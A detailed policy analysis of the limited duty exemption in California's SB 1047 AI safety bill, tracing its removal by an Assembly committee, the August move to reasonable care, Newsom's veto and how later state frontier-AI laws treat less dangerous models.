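These limits would matter less for an exemption. Testing without safeguards was the right approach, because the bill required developers to account for safeguards being removed. The lack of defenders and the head start make the result weaker evidence that Astra could cause $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, but the state did not have to prove that it could. OpenAI would have needed reasonable assurance that Astra was not even close to such a capability, and it could hardly have claimed that after these results.

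Unlike the bill, OpenAI's Critical threshold has no minimum amount of damage, so a model could reach it by breaking into well-protected systems even if the attack would cause far less damage than the bill's $500 million. But the threshold requires a model to work largely on its own, while the bill also counted help given to a human attacker. A model below the Critical level could therefore still have been hazardous under the bill.

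Irregular and the AI Security Institute used different targets, so their findings do not contradict each other. But a developer that had relied on Irregular's negative finding would have had to reconsider it within about three months.

### Whether weaker models could still have qualified

A lack of dangerous capabilities would have been easiest to show for narrow models. A weather model that can't read or write text can't explain how to make a pathogen, and any sensible reading of the modification clause would have ignored the possibility of retraining it as a chatbot.

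The best precedent among general-purpose models is Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic tested it and concluded that it did not need the stronger protections against weapons misuse. A developer claiming the exemption would have had to make a similar decision, and would also have needed evidence on cyberattacks and autonomous crime. Anthropic's decision suggests that developers could have gathered the biological evidence in early 2025.

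GPT-5.6 Sol is a less promising candidate. It failed every run on Zero Energy, but that was the institute's hardest network, so the failures are weak evidence that Sol couldn't carry out an easier but still very damaging attack. OpenAI had already rated Sol "High" for cyber capability. A better candidate would have failed at simple attacks even with substantial help, as OpenAI's models did in July 2025.

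Mowshowitz argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the exemption had handled false positives, harmless models caught by the bill, very well. A company only had to point out that its model was less capable than the best models known to be non-hazardous. But someone first had to show that those models were non-hazardous. By August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released leading models that they could not clear on biological risk. A company planning a weaker model could not have used those for comparison, and would have needed an older model that its developer had cleared.

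The cost condition would also have made the exemption harder to obtain for general-purpose models over time, because as computing got cheaper, the smallest newly covered models would have become larger and probably more capable.

The bill's baseline worked in the opposite direction. Better training methods would also have improved the models too cheap for the bill to cover. Once those models could help with a weapon as much as a covered model could, the covered model would no longer have made the harm significantly easier to cause. Its developer could then have qualified for the exemption without the model becoming any safer.

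## How an Assembly committee removed the exemption in June 2024

After the Senate passed SB 1047, the bill went to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard it on 18 June. The committee's staff had rewritten much of the bill, and their version deleted the limited duty exemption. The new text appeared on 20 June.

Wiener opened by accepting the committee's amendments, "including the removal of limited duty exemption", according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). He did not defend the exemption or give a reason for accepting its removal, and no other speaker on the bill mentioned it.

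Members had little time to study the changes. Joe Patterson, the vice-chair, said people had gathered near his office the day before to try to work out what the amendments did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair, apologised for the short notice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) records eight votes in favour and none against, with Patterson and two others not voting.

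Bauer-Kahan, a former regulatory lawyer, told the hearing that she wanted a bill "that people can actually follow". She was talking about the whole bill, but the exemption was one of the hardest parts to follow. Deleting it also eliminated the problems of a circular definition of hazardous capability, missing benchmarks, an awkward filing deadline and exemptions that rested on other exemptions. That is a reasonable argument for the deletion, but her staff's written analysis gave two different ones.

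### Judging a model before it exists

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called it confusing that developers had to assess a model "before it exists", and quoted the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 argument in support. The Chamber overlooked the option of claiming the exemption after testing. The committee's analysis does not explain this option, but the provision appears a few pages later in the text to be deleted.

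If the difficulty was judging a model before it was trained, the committee could have deleted the pre-training route to the exemption and kept the post-training one. This would have been easy to draft because the two routes were in separate subdivisions, (a) and (c). Every developer would have trained its model under the full duties, tested it, and claimed the exemption only if the results supported the claim. No company could have relied on a rival's exemption. The missing benchmarks would not have mattered, since only the pre-training comparison used them.

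Under this change, companies whose models lagged behind the frontier would have lost the easier route to the exemption and would have needed their own protocol, security measures and tests. But full removal had the same effects and also left them with the continuing duties.

The committee also kept a requirement that developers predict a model's risk before training it. Before training, a developer's safety and security protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the 5 June text, a company with a pre-training exemption could skip the protocol. The committee's amendments required every developer of a covered model to write one. Because the exemption had been optional, anyone who believed that nobody can judge a model before it exists should have objected more to this requirement.

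Two less noticed amendments came closer to addressing the Chamber's complaint that the bill stopped companies from training models. The 5 June text required developers to refrain from starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained. The committee replaced this with a duty to take reasonable measures against such risks. It also worried that "refrain" might only require a company to try its best not to release a dangerous model, so it banned commercial or public use outright if the risk was unreasonable. The bill's only outright ban therefore applied after training, when the developer would have test results to rely on.

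### Whether crossing the threshold made a model dangerous

The committee's second reason, according to its analysis, was that the bill rests on the idea that advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", so it "makes little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models".

This treats the threshold as a finding of danger. Greenblatt, who supported the exemption, saw the threshold as the first of two filters. It identifies the models worth examining, and the exemption then releases those that turn out to be harmless. Similarly, an airport metal detector is useful even though staff let most of the people who set it off through after a search.

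The committee's analysis fits the filter reading better. On the previous page, it accepts that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove completely harmless and gives this as one reason for letting the Frontier Model Division change the threshold. If every model above 10^26 were inherently risky, the division would have no good reason to raise the threshold.

There was a better argument available. A second filter sometimes releases a dangerous model, and whether it is worth having depends on how often that happens and how much harm follows. Suppose that 10 percent of covered models are hazardous, that the duties cost $5 million per model, and that the exemption would release 80 percent of the harmless ones. It then saves, on average,

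0.9 × 0.8 × $5 million = $3.6 million per covered model.

Suppose it also wrongly releases 30 percent of the hazardous models, and that each of these mistakes adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe costs $500 million, the bill's minimum for a cyberattack, the expected loss is

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 × $500 million = $0.75 million per covered model.

On these invented figures, the exemption is worth keeping, and would be for any harm below $2.4 billion. A serious pandemic would cost far more, so a legislator mainly worried about biological weapons could reasonably have voted to delete the exemption, particularly given how hard it is to show that a model lacks a capability. The analysis did not make this argument. It noted that developers would "self-certify", but did not address how reliable their tests would be.

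### What took over the exemption's work

Under the 5 June text, a developer could rebut the presumption that its model was dangerous. The 20 June text made the presumption conclusive, so even evidence that a model was harmless could not fully exempt its developer from the bill.

When the committee removed the exemption, it kept "reasonable assurance" as the standard for the protocol and kept the penalty of perjury for false certificates. The bill's next version, dated 3 July, contained both. The bill adopted a standard of reasonable care only in August, through a separate amendment.

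#### The protocol and the risk assessment

Every developer now needed a protocol before training a model. Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm. In these two steps, developers had to answer much the same question as under the exemption, but a favourable answer had less effect.

The old protocol had to name tests that would show the absence of hazardous capabilities, with a margin for safety, while the new one had to name tests that would show the absence of *unreasonable risk*, which also depends on safeguards. As a rough approximation, the risk is q × f, where q is the chance that a model could enable a critical harm and f is the chance that its safeguards would fail. A strong model with q at 10 percent and f at 20 percent carries a 2 percent risk, the same as a weak model with q at 2 percent and no safeguards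 (f = 100 percent). Only the weak model's developer might have qualified for the exemption, but under the new text both developers could argue that their risk was reasonable.

The new text required tests of more models but made the instructions for testing less specific. Developers no longer had to describe how outside experts would try to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities, or how the tests built in a margin for safety. They only had to describe how the tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications. One mention of "hazardous capabilities" remained in the rules on protocols, although the bill no longer defined the term.

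Some duties adjusted themselves to a harmless model, because the text required only what was reasonable or appropriate. Others did not:

| Duty in the 20 June text | Lighter for a harmless model? |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Yes, it had to be appropriate to the model's risks |
| Ability to shut the model down fully | No |
| Written protocol, with tests that others could repeat | No, though the tests could be simpler |
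| Assessment before use or release | No |
| Safeguards against critical harm | Yes, only reasonable ones |
| Sworn certificate within 30 days of release, then one each year | No |
| Outside audit from 2028 | No |

In the yearly certificate, a senior officer had to state which critical harms the model might cause, how likely the protocol was to fail, and how they had checked the company's compliance. For a weather model, the first two answers would have been short, but checking compliance would have taken as much work as for any other model.

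Skipping these duties could have been expensive even if the model was harmless. The bill summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists harm or an imminent threat as a condition for damages and injunctions, but not for civil penalties. On a $100 million model, a first penalty could have reached $10 million. Wiener, however, told the hearing that the Attorney General could sue "only if a catastrophic harm has happened" and the developer had not done the safety evaluation.

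#### The power to change the threshold

The Frontier Model Division would have to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after, updating the compute threshold for covered models. It would have to follow the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and target the models that posed the greatest risk of enabling critical harms. If it issued no regulation, the 10^26 threshold would stay in force. A new five-member board, with seats for academia, the AI industry and the open-source community, would supervise the division.

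Because it worked by changing a threshold, this power could exempt a whole size class of models but not an individual harmless model. The state, rather than the developer, now had to initiate any exemption. A company could send the division good evidence that its model was harmless and hope for a new regulation, but it had no right to an exemption in the meantime.

The Chamber of Commerce objected that the division now had "expanded authority" over the threshold. But the division could do little to extend the bill to more newly trained models, because it could not change the $100 million condition.

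Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* cites a rough estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so lowering the division's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would have covered no new models, while raising it above 1.4 × 10^26 would have exempted some.

For fine-tuning, the committee replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed amount of computation. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would create a new covered model. No dollar minimum applied to the fine-tuning itself, and the division could change the threshold from 2027. At Clark's price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million. A company that spent about a fifth of the sum Wiener and the committee kept mentioning could therefore have taken on all the duties, with no exemption to claim if the result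 was harmless. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* notes that the August amendments added a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

The committee also had doubts about how its rule treated the original developer, who remained responsible for everything that others did to its model below the fine-tuning threshold. The committee wrote in its analysis that it was "not clear" that anyone could guarantee a model's safety across so much retraining. Yet the protocol had to give reasonable assurance about those modified versions. The exemption had imposed a similar burden, but only on developers who chose to claim it.

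The division did not last long. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists its elimination among the August changes.

#### The $100 million floor

Wiener assured the hearing that the $100 million condition, introduced on 5 June, would not change. That condition served part of the exemption's purpose by keeping small developers out of the bill entirely, but it did not help anyone who spent a lot of money on a harmless model.

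One of the two main opposition witnesses described exactly this case. The witness represented a San Diego company that forecasts weather for farmers, wineries and conservation groups. The company's current model was too small for the bill to cover, but the witness could imagine spending $100 million to train better ones, and feared liability if an arsonist used a forecast to pick a dry day to start a forest fire.

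The company could probably have claimed the exemption before training by comparing its model with a smaller one that clearly had no hazardous capabilities. Under the committee's text, it would have needed a protocol, a shutdown capability, yearly sworn certificates and eventually an auditor. The fear about arson had little basis in either version of the bill, since people can get weather forecasts without a covered model.

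#### Audits

From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The 3 July text replaced this rule with a yearly audit, so an auditor could no longer hold up a release by withholding a certificate.

The committee could instead have applied the audit requirement to the exemption, for example by letting developers claim an exemption after testing only if an accredited auditor confirmed the results. That would have addressed the objection to self-certification and still exempted harmless models, but exemptions would have been unaudited or unavailable until the accreditation scheme was running.

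#### A narrower definition of critical harm

The old definition of hazardous capability had excluded cases where a model's help made little difference. The committee deleted that definition and added a narrower exclusion for harms that came from publicly accessible information in a model's output. The new exclusion applied to a chatbot that repeated a chemistry textbook, but not to an autonomous robot with a knife, which the committee wanted the bill to cover.

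The committee called its wording imperfect, partly because the information online might have come from another advanced AI. The California Legislature's 3 July text therefore required the information to be accessible from sources other than a covered model. The same amendments excluded harms from a model combined with other software unless the model had materially contributed to the software's ability to cause them. This change addressed Foster's example of a harmless model combined with a dangerous one, and would have made the exemption easier to claim if it had still existed.

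### Reactions to the removal

Greenblatt regretted the change because he thought it made compliance notably more expensive and, as far as he could tell, did nothing for safety. He became less sure that the bill was good, though he still expected it to do more good than harm.

He thought that developers of harmless models could still manage by making a safety case, an organised argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. They would argue that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The 20 June text allowed this. A developer could name demanding biology and hacking tests in its protocol, commit to counting the model as safe enough if it clearly failed them, and run the tests after training. If the model did clearly fail, the developer could conclude in its assessment that the model was not reasonably capable of critical harm, add few safeguards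 and release it. The developer would still have owed every duty marked "No" in the table above.

According to Greenblatt, companies behind the frontier lost the most, because they could no longer claim an exemption before training. At the hearing, Chris Painter, policy director of METR, which took no position on the bill, estimated that testing a model for the capabilities in question took a few weeks and cost between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million. A frontier company would have paid for such tests under either version of the bill. Developer B, from the earlier example, had planned to rely on Developer A's exemption and run no such tests. Testing that cost $3 million would have added 2.5 percent to the $120 million B spent on computing, not counting security, paperwork and audits.

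Greenblatt's claim about safety is harder to accept. Under the 5 June text, B could release a model that turned out stronger than predicted without testing it for hazardous capabilities, but the committee's text required B to assess it. Greenblatt had also asked what would happen to a company like B if a court struck down the exemption it relied on, and deleting the exemption removed that problem. The gain may have been small, since few companies would have spent $100 million on a model and also badly misjudged its strength. Keeping only the exemption based on tests would have achieved most of that gain with less burden.

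Mowshowitz had praised the exemption in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, which covered the 5 June text, and complained that critics "willfully misrepresented that clause over and over". He also expected the new $100 million condition to matter little in practice. He reasoned that a company training on what $100 million could buy in 2026 would be behind somebody's larger model and could claim an exemption anyway, so being outside the bill would save it only some paperwork. That reasoning no longer held after the committee removed the exemption, because a company that spent $101 million on computing then had all the duties and one that spent $99 million had none. Mowshowitz kept supporting the bill, and in August his *Guide to SB 1047* called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

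The industry groups that had attacked the exemption still opposed the bill without it. Ronak Daylami, speaking for the Chamber of Commerce, told the hearing that she was still reviewing the amendments. She appreciated the "more straightforward list of requirements", but said the changes did very little to address the Chamber's fundamental concerns. She still objected to "impossible pre-training requirements", now citing the shutdown capability as her example. TechNet, Chamber of Progress and other trade groups also restated their opposition.

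This was consistent, since a group that considers an exemption unusable loses nothing without it. But the committee had accepted the Chamber's argument without winning its support. No one at the hearing asked for the exemption to be repaired. Safety groups had wanted outside audits, which the committee gave them, and Wiener had already agreed to the deletion.

One trade group, California Life Sciences, did want an exemption for its industry. Its representative, Dean Grafilo, said that it opposed the bill unless amended and was discussing an exemption with Wiener's staff. An industry-wide exemption would have been cruder than the one the committee was deleting, because it would have covered dangerous biology models along with harmless ones. The limited duty exemption would have required a drug company to show that its model was harmless.

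The bill then went to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which passed it on 2 July, according to Foley & Lardner. The text published the next day did not restore the exemption.

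## The move to reasonable care in August 2024 and the veto

The amendments Wiener announced on 15 August 2024 changed the standard for the remaining duties and the penalties for ignoring them, but did not restore the exemption. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides whether costly bills go forward, passed the amended bill that day by 11 votes to 3. The new wording appeared in the texts of 19 and 22 August, and the Legislature made no further amendments.

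### What Anthropic asked for

Many of the changes match requests in a letter Anthropic had sent to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, on 23 July. Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but promised its support if the Legislature made a long list of changes.

Anthropic objected to officials judging safety and security protocols, and suing for large penalties, before anything had gone wrong. It did not object to the protocols themselves. It had already applied its own Responsible Scaling Policy to two product launches, and it thought such a policy was a reasonable burden for anyone who could spend $100 million on a model. But Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting their policy, and the first launch still exposed many ambiguities. The company thought a new state office with no experience of building frontier models might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

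Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence. Developers would have to write and publish a protocol, but could decide what went into it. Before a catastrophe, the state could sue only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened and a substandard protocol had materially contributed, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic accepted that a laptop maker should not be liable when a terrorist uses its product, because the maker can't realistically prevent that, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse.

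Anthropic's plan would have come close to exempting harmless models. A weather company, for example, could have published two pages explaining why its model was not dangerous, and done little else. Anthropic did not ask to restore the limited duty exemption, and few developers would have needed it under this plan.

Liability is a limited deterrent because a company can't lose more than it owns. A company worth $10 billion faces the same maximum loss whether its model might do $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the larger harm.

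Wiener accepted some of the requests. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

| What Anthropic requested | What the final text did |
|---|---|
| Sharply limit lawsuits before any harm | Limited penalties but not injunctions |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Did so |
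| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Did so, but gave its main powers to another agency |
| Let the state raise the compute threshold | Let the state move it in either direction |
| Remove references to perjury | Did so |
| Publish redacted protocols | Did so, and required redacted audit reports too |
| Stop requiring computing clusters to check their customers | Kept the requirement |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept the 72-hour deadline |

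The July letter also pointed out a catch-22 that, unlike the Chamber of Commerce's, was in the bill's text. The 3 July version required a developer to assess a model "before using" it, but nobody can test a model without using it. The August amendments exempted use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation. They also extended the ban on unreasonably risky models, which had covered commercial and public use, to a company's other internal uses.

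### Who enforced the bill, and when

The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, took over three of its tasks: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The Board of Frontier Models remained and grew from five to nine members, with new seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The board had to approve any new threshold before it took effect.

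The final text required developers to send the Attorney General a "statement of compliance" instead of a certificate sworn under penalty of perjury. The July version had required the senior officer to specify the critical harms that a model might reasonably cause. The final text required only "an assessment" of them, which is easier to sign honestly when experts disagree. Existing law on false documents still applied, and the Attorney General could bring a civil suit over misleading statements about a protocol that broke other state laws.

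The rules on lawsuits before any harm changed in two opposite ways:

- **Civil penalties:** Under the July text, the Attorney General could seek them for any violation from 2026. The final text required a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.
- **Injunctions:** Under the July text, a court could grant one only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The final text dropped that condition.

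Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, played down the second change. He wrote in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California law already reserves injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That may be too reassuring, because the California Supreme Court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that when a government sues under a law that expressly provides for injunctions, and will probably win, courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption. Anthropic also remained uneasy and called the power "a vector for overreach".

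Commentators described these rules in ways that don't quite match the text. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, said the Attorney General could seek an injunction only after a catastrophe, a limit the final text did not contain. Mowshowitz wrote that fines required a critical harm, but the text set no minimum amount of damage.

### What "reasonable care" means

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care shifted the standard from a result to the developer's conduct. The July text required a protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text required it to set out protections that would meet the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" such a model.

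When the evidence is poor, a developer can take reasonable care and still lack reasonable assurance. In the earlier example, a model still had a 7 percent chance of being hazardous after a test found nothing. If no better test existed, its developer might already have taken every reasonable step.

Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused harm as a result. To decide whether the defendant fell short, a court asks what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. A defendant can fall short despite good intentions, and a bad outcome alone does not prove carelessness.

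The American judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. If a precaution costs B, and would reduce the probability of a loss L by P, leaving it out is careless when

B < P × L.

Courts treat this as a guide rather than a required calculation, but it shows why a less capable model calls for less precaution. In an invented example, hiring outside experts to attack a model's safeguards costs $1 million, and the possible harm is $500 million. For a strong model, the experts' work lowers the chance of that harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which is worth $2.5 million, so a careful developer hires them. For a much weaker model, it lowers the chance from 0.01 percent to 0.005 percent, which is worth only $25,000, so the developer can reasonably decide not to hire them.

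#### Industry practice

Industry practice is evidence of what reasonable care requires, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

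The final text of SB 1047 took the same approach. A court had to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. It also had to compare the protocol with those of developers with "comparably powerful models". All these factors were "relevant but not conclusive". The July text had put similar factors into model jury instructions, which the state's Judicial Council could have declined to adopt.

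The comparison with similar models would have helped developers of weaker ones, since a court would not have expected them to take the same precautions as frontier developers. It would have worked less well for unusual models. If only one company had spent $100 million on a weather model, for example, a court would have had no similar model to compare it with.

#### Foreseeable risks

Negligence law requires people to guard against dangers they knew about or should have anticipated. This standard was more lenient toward developers than the exemption's rule, under which even a competitor's secret discovery could count against them. Under reasonable care, such a discovery would matter only if a careful developer should have found the same problem.

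### Capability as a matter of degree

The August text no longer separated models that qualified for the exemption from those that did not. But a developer's duties still depended on a model's capability, because a court would expect more tests and stronger safeguards for a model that could do more damage. Under the final text, developers were to assess what a model was "reasonably capable" of and choose "appropriate" safeguards.

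The exemption had placed the burden of proof on the developer, but the final text probably moved it to the state. The text did not specify who had the burden in a lawsuit, so the ordinary negligence rule would presumably have applied, and the Attorney General would have had to prove a lack of care.

But neither the agency nor the board had a procedure for confirming in advance that a model was harmless or that a developer had been careful enough. The developer would have had to decide for itself, release the model and see whether the Attorney General disagreed.

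When the limited duty exemption was dropped, developers lost a defined set of conditions that, if met, would have freed them from most of the bill's duties. The loss was smaller than it sounds because the Attorney General could always have challenged an exemption later.

In return, developers got a standard that courts have applied for well over a century, and that lawyers and insurers understand. Developers already owed this duty under California's general negligence law, which applied with or without SB 1047 and which the final text left in force. The results could still have been hard to predict. The old cases are about tugs and barges, and the first developer to go to trial would have had little idea how a jury would judge a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

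Audits might have added some detail to the reasonable care standard. The final text required one every year from 2026, two years earlier than the July text. Anthropic noted that auditors would have to check compliance with the whole section, including the duty of reasonable care. It thought this could produce well-defined standards or distract auditors from the parts that mattered for safety. The bill required developers to undergo the audits but not to adopt the recommendations.

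#### Whether the new standard was weaker

Consumer Watchdog wrote that the August amendments loosened developers' legal liability. Calvin presented the new standard as a clarification, because models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm.

The change lowered the standard for the most capable models. If nobody could find out whether a model was dangerous, its developer would have struggled to meet the reasonable assurance standard but would have had a good defence under reasonable care.

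The rules on testing also became looser. Under the July version, a developer's protocol had to name specific tests and the passing results before training began. The final text required only a testing procedure at that stage, and the developer would record the actual tests and results before release. Anthropic had called the old rule impractical because training can last several months and companies keep improving their tests. The objection was fair, but the change also removed the protection of a pass mark fixed in advance.

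In other cases, reasonable care could require more than reasonable assurance. A developer that is 98 percent sure its model is safe might have reasonable assurance, but if a $10,000 precaution would remove most of the remaining risk of a $500 million harm, skipping the precaution would be careless.

The ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model also remained, and it did not mention care. Read literally, it applied even to a developer that had done everything right. In July the ban covered an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause a critical harm. The final August text softened this slightly by changing "can" to "will", which leaves more room to take safeguards into account because "can" is closer to a test of capability.

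### What the developer of a harmless model still had to do

Under the final text, a company that spent $120 million on computing to train a model only on weather records, using 1.5 × 10^26 operations, could not have claimed an exemption.

If training starts on 1 March 2026, the company must have reasonable cybersecurity and a way to shut the model down completely by that date. It must consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, which is possible if electricity companies rely on its forecasts. It also needs a written protocol that explains how it will test for critical harms, how the tests deal with later modifications, and whether the model could help create other dangerous models, though most of these answers are short for a weather model. The company has to put a senior employee in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send that copy to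 the Attorney General.

Before selling its first forecast on 1 September, the company must assess whether the model is reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, and record any tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It must also take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people can trace the model's actions back to the model, though this might require almost nothing in this case.

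The company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, then has until 1 October to send the first statement of compliance. Another is due every year while the model is in use, along with an outside audit and a review of the protocol. If the company retires the model in September 2031, it has to keep its protocol, test records and audit reports until September 2036. It also has to report safety incidents and tell its staff about the whistleblower rules.

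The company's legal risk, however, would have been much smaller than under the July text, which allowed a penalty of up to $12 million for a first violation on this model, even if the violation hurt nobody. Under the final text, the company would have faced no penalty for failing to hire an auditor for a harmless weather model, because the failure would have caused no injury, damage or imminent threat. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order an audit.

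For developers of harmless models, the limit on penalties probably mattered more than the move to reasonable care, which reduced the duties that already varied with risk but left the protocol, statements and audits in place. The limit on penalties made mistakes in those much less expensive, but a company that wanted to obey the law would still have had to do all the paperwork.

### The final votes and the veto

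The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the California Legislature's record. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, so opposition grew even though Wiener had softened the text.

The August amendments won over some critics. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters, and Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) said the amendments added flexibility and clarity, but still saw substantial problems with how the bill worked.

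Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the argument that the state had no role in regulating such risks. His main objection was to using cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate, regardless of their actual risks. He thought this would go wrong in two ways:

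- Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and the public would have a false sense of security.
- The bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

Newsom also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also complained that the governor's office had not offered this input while there was still time to change the text.

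### Whether the exemption would have answered the veto

Newsom did not mention the exemption, so any view of how it would have affected his decision is inference.

The limited duty exemption could not have addressed Newsom's first complaint, because it could only release models from the bill's duties and could not extend those duties to more models. A specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations would have been outside the bill with or without the exemption. Even the performance clause that Wiener dropped in June would probably not have covered such a model, because it was based on general performance.

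The exemption would have partly answered Newsom's second complaint. It was the only provision that allowed a large model to be assessed individually and exempted if it was harmless, which is close to what he meant by evaluating a system's actual risks. The weather company would have been a good example to give him.

But Newsom's examples were about how people use a system, while the exemption depended on what a model could do. A shop might use a frontier chatbot only for a basic function, such as answering questions about opening hours, but the model's developer would not have qualified for the exemption if the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. The bill's drafters had a good reason for this, since someone who stole the model would not be limited to the shop's use of it. Even with the exemption, Newsom's objection would therefore have remained for general-purpose models,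 which mattered most to the large AI companies.

The final text already tied some duties to risk through the reasonable care standard, which Newsom did not acknowledge. His criticism was accurate for the protocol, the statements and the audits, which applied to every covered model.

Keeping the exemption would probably not have saved the bill. It would have weakened one of Newsom's two arguments but not the other, and it would have kept the provision that industry groups had attacked most confidently.

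However, his two complaints make a case for some kind of exemption in a broader law. Suppose a lower threshold covered 200 models, of which 10 were hazardous (these figures are also invented). The law would cover more of the small but dangerous models that worried Newsom, but it would also impose the full duties on the developers of 190 harmless ones unless they could get an exemption. A broader law therefore has a greater need for a second step that assesses what each model can do.

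After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to propose a different framework. The California Assembly's staff described the group's work a year later, when Wiener had introduced a new bill.

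## How later laws in California, New York and Illinois treat less dangerous models

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. California enacted SB 53, also by Wiener, in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. None revived the limited duty exemption. Such an exemption is less necessary under these laws than it was under SB 1047, because they leave out narrow models, reserve the heavier duties for companies with large revenues, and mostly require developers to publish information.

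### The working group's advice on thresholds

The working group that Newsom convened after the veto published its final report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the group. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, quotes the report at length.

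The group had doubts about compute thresholds, but thought that if lawmakers used them, they might work best as "an initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny". Greenblatt similarly viewed SB 1047's threshold as a first filter. The group's view is hard to reconcile with the committee's June 2024 argument against the exemption.

The report also compared thresholds by how early a developer can tell whether one applies, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does fairly well on the first two. A model's capabilities do badly on all three, since nobody can test a model before training and the developer controls access afterwards. Revenue does well on all three but doesn't measure anything about the model itself.

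The group nevertheless called general thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable". It said that small companies, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. A revenue threshold could also catch a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. The group wanted lawmakers to be able to replace whatever measure they chose, as well as adjust the cutoff.

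### Which models and developers SB 53 covers

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A foundation model must meet three conditions:

- its developer trained it on a broad data set;
- its developer designed it for generality of output;
- people can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

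A model trained only on weather records doesn't meet these conditions, however much compute it uses. The weather company that would have needed an exemption under SB 1047 therefore has no duties under SB 53, and it doesn't have to test anything or file a certificate to show this.

SB 53's definition is a simple way to exclude many harmless models, but it depends on a model's breadth rather than its danger. A very large model trained only on virology data might also fall outside the law, although it could be much more dangerous than a chatbot. In this respect, Newsom's complaint about specialised models applies more strongly to SB 53 than to SB 1047.

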